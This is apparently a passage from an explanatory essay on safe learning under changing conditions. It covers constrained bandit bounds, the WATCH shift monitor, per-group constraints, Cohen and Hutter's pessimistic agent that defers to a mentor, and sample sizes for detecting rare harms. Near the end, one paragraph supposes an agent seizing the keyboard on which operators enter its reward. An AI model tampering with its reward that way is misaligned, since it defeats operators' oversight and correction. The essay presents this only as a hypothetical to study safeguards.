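If conditions can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and violations of a loss limit grow more slowly than the number of rounds, n. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the guarantee weaken with the amount of change, C. To calculate C, it measures the distance in each round between the actions' current average harm and the best-fitting fixed values, then adds up these distances. For a learner that sees only the results of its own choices, total violations are on the order of √n + C and regret is on the order of √n + C√n, ignoring logarithms.

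Suppose one page's complaint rate rises by one percentage point halfway through 10,000 rounds. C is then 50, so the bound on violations is about 150 and the bound on regret is about 5,100. If the rate rises by five points instead, C is 250 and the regret bound exceeds 10,000, the maximum possible regret. The learner may do much better in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything about how well it learns.

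Stronger protection is possible when change is gradual. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) proves that a learner can satisfy a changing constraint in every round if the constraint never shifts by more than a known amount between rounds. The learner keeps that amount as a margin. If the complaint rate of any action can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points per round and the limit is 2%, the learner picks an action that would have had a rate of at most 1.9% in the previous round.

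The learner must start with a safe action and, after each round, see how every action would have done. Zonlex cannot see the results of actions it didn't take. If the constraint keeps moving by 0.0001 per round, the margin also adds about 0.01 per round to the regret bound, ignoring constants, however long the learner runs. An abrupt change in the constraint can make safety impossible to guarantee.

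Experiments support adjusting the constraint as conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) compared three agents under strong change. The unconstrained agent earned high rewards but committed many violations. The agent with fixed constraints committed fewer, and the agent whose constraints adapted to current and predicted conditions committed the fewest. One of the adaptive constraints makes the agent more cautious when the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt.

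### Noticing a change in time

A population can shift even if each person's response stays the same. Suppose a language model makes false claims in 1% of its answers to ordinary questions and 20% of its answers to medical ones. If 10% of questions are medical, the overall rate of false claims is 2.9%, which is within a 5% limit. If half are medical, the rate is 10.5%, although the model has not changed. Prinster and colleagues say that the developer may then have to recalibrate their method or accept a gap in the guarantee, and they recommend monitoring for such shifts.

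Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, developed a monitor for detecting changes in the data. It ranks each new case by the size of the system's prediction error, compared with earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and raises an alarm if the stake reaches, say, 100. If nothing changes, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/100.

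A simple version would also raise alarms about harmless changes. For example, a hospital's predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may become more accurate if it starts to see more young adults. *WATCH* therefore reweights the earlier cases to match the new mix of patients. It raises an alarm only if the reweighting fails, such as when patients are much older than any in the data or a new strain affects children more severely.

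On three datasets, with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the *WATCH* monitor took an average of 115 to 192 cases to detect a harmful change. A method that tracked the system's errors directly took 475 to 813. The advantage mostly disappeared when both methods only had to keep false alarms infrequent. *WATCH* then took 102 to 157 cases, and the fastest version of the other method took 111 to 193.

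Harm can continue until the alarm goes off. If a page's mean reward drops from 0.5 to 0.3, Zonlex loses 38 in expected reward over a delay of 190 visitors, which it can probably tolerate. A delay of 190 patients may be far too long for a hospital, and the wait is even longer if the hospital learns each patient's true outcome only days later. Returning to the baseline after an alarm helps only if the change has not also made the baseline worse.

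### The average has to be worth protecting

Suppose one in ten of Zonlex's visitors uses a screen reader, and the reward reflects how useful a page is to its visitor. The default page has a reward of 0.5 for every visitor.

| Page | Value to nine in ten visitors | Value to one in ten visitors | Average | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 100% |
| New page A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 95% |
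| New page B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.450 | 90% |
| New page C | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.565 | 113% |

Page A halves the value for one group and benefits nobody, yet it keeps 95% of the baseline's reward. At α = 0.1, the constraint allows even page B. A learner that cannot tell the groups apart will eventually show everyone page C, because it has the highest average. The stage-wise constraint stops the learner from using a saved budget to offset harm, but it still allows all three new pages because they reach the floor of 0.45.

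Zonlex can protect the group by giving it its own constraint. In this example Zonlex would also earn more, since showing page C to most visitors and the default page to those with screen readers averages 0.59. However, the learner must then gather evidence for each group separately. Because only one visitor in ten belongs to the group, the learner first tries an unknown page on that group at about the 100th visitor instead of about the 10th. Estimating the page's value to the group within 0.1 takes about 185 of its members, or about 1,850 visitors in total.

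With 20 groups, each needs about 335 members for all the estimates to hold at the same time with 95% confidence. The company also has to know which groups to protect, because it cannot write a constraint for a group it can't identify from its records.

Prinster and colleagues consider an average guarantee the natural choice for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population. Guarantees for individual situations are stronger, but they require further assumptions or more cautious bounds.

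### The harm has to be recoverable

A saved budget cannot cover a permanent loss, such as a customer who never returns after seeing a pushy sales page. Garcelon and colleagues rule out such losses in the proof for CUCRL2 by assuming that every policy eventually reaches every state.

Without this assumption, an agent cannot safely find out by trial which actions are irreversible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that can leave a decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as it learns. In each round it takes these steps:

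1. It selects the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%.
2. It finds the worst value that each possible policy has in any of these models and picks the policy whose worst value is highest. This is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how much the mentor would earn in that world.
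4. It lets the mentor choose the action if this amount exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive number, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The threshold β determines which dangers the agent considers. Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 in all of them, and a new plan is worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0. At β = 95%, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the new plan, whose worst value is 0.6. At β = 98%, it considers all three and keeps the familiar plan. If the mentor would earn 0.7 in the sampled world and the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 10% chance of deferring to the mentor at this higher threshold.

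Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/w.

Here w is the agent's initial probability for a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. This model and the true one make the same predictions before the event, so no evidence gathered before then can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps this model in its selection, and under this model any plan that causes the event is worth nothing.

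The guarantee covers an event if the agent's collection contains the true world and a program of limited complexity could recognize the event. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it beforehand. This is a major advantage over a shield or a loss limit, both of which require the designers to specify the harm.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But these results give no limit on how long the learning takes or how often the agent defers during that time.

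The main obstacle is that nobody can calculate the probabilities the agent needs for a collection of models broad enough to include the real world. The threshold β may also have to be very close to 100%. If w is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all actions for an initial period, which could make the true model much more probable before the agent takes over.

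Even an ideal version would not protect against everything, because the mentor can still cause the event, and the theorem no longer applies once it has happened. The theorem also covers good events. Showing a new page for the first time is an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave that to the mentor. The agent can improve on what the mentor does, but it depends on the mentor to try anything fundamentally new.

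Pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. If operators type the reward on a keyboard, an ordinary agent may decide to take over the keyboard. A pessimistic agent would also consider a model in which the reward depends on whether the operators are satisfied, and in that model tampering is worth little. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument and ask for more rigorous evidence before anyone relies on it.

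### The harm has to be frequent enough to detect

Suppose a new treatment causes serious harm with probability p. The chance of seeing no serious harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires about 3/p trials with no serious harm.

| Harm rate to rule out | Harm-free trials needed | Time at ten patients a day |
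|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 820 years |

A busy website could run 30,000 trials in a day, but a hospital would need years. If one patient is harmed, the number of trials needed to show a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000. Even a treatment with half the allowed rate, 1 in 20,000, would have only a 22% chance of harming no one in 30,000 trials.

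The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 patients each receive ten doses and the harm comes from an allergy, the 30,000 doses provide little more information than 3,000 trials. The doses can rule out a harm rate of about 1 in 1,000 patients, but not 1 in 10,000.

Comparing a new option with the baseline takes even more data. If the baseline harms one person in 10,000 and the new option harms two, a trial needs about 185,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

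Rare harm can also mislead a learner whose reward includes it. Suppose a new page earns 0.5 per visitor but costs Zonlex 1,000 in damages once in 10,000 visits. Its true mean is 0.4, below the floor of 0.45, yet there is a 90% chance that no damages occur in the first 1,000 visits. Confidence bounds that assume rewards between 0 and 1 are invalid here. With the correct range, Hoeffding's inequality would require about a million times as many visitors for the same precision.

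When the harm is severe, engineers usually do better to rely on knowledge other than accident counts. If they know what causes the harm, they can forbid that cause with a shield. They can also count near misses. If one near miss in 100 leads to an accident, an accident rate of one in 10,000 trials corresponds to a near-miss rate of one in 100 trials, which 299 trials without a near miss can rule out. This calculation works only if a near miss is no more likely to lead to an accident under the new policy than under the old one, and the 299 trials cannot confirm that.
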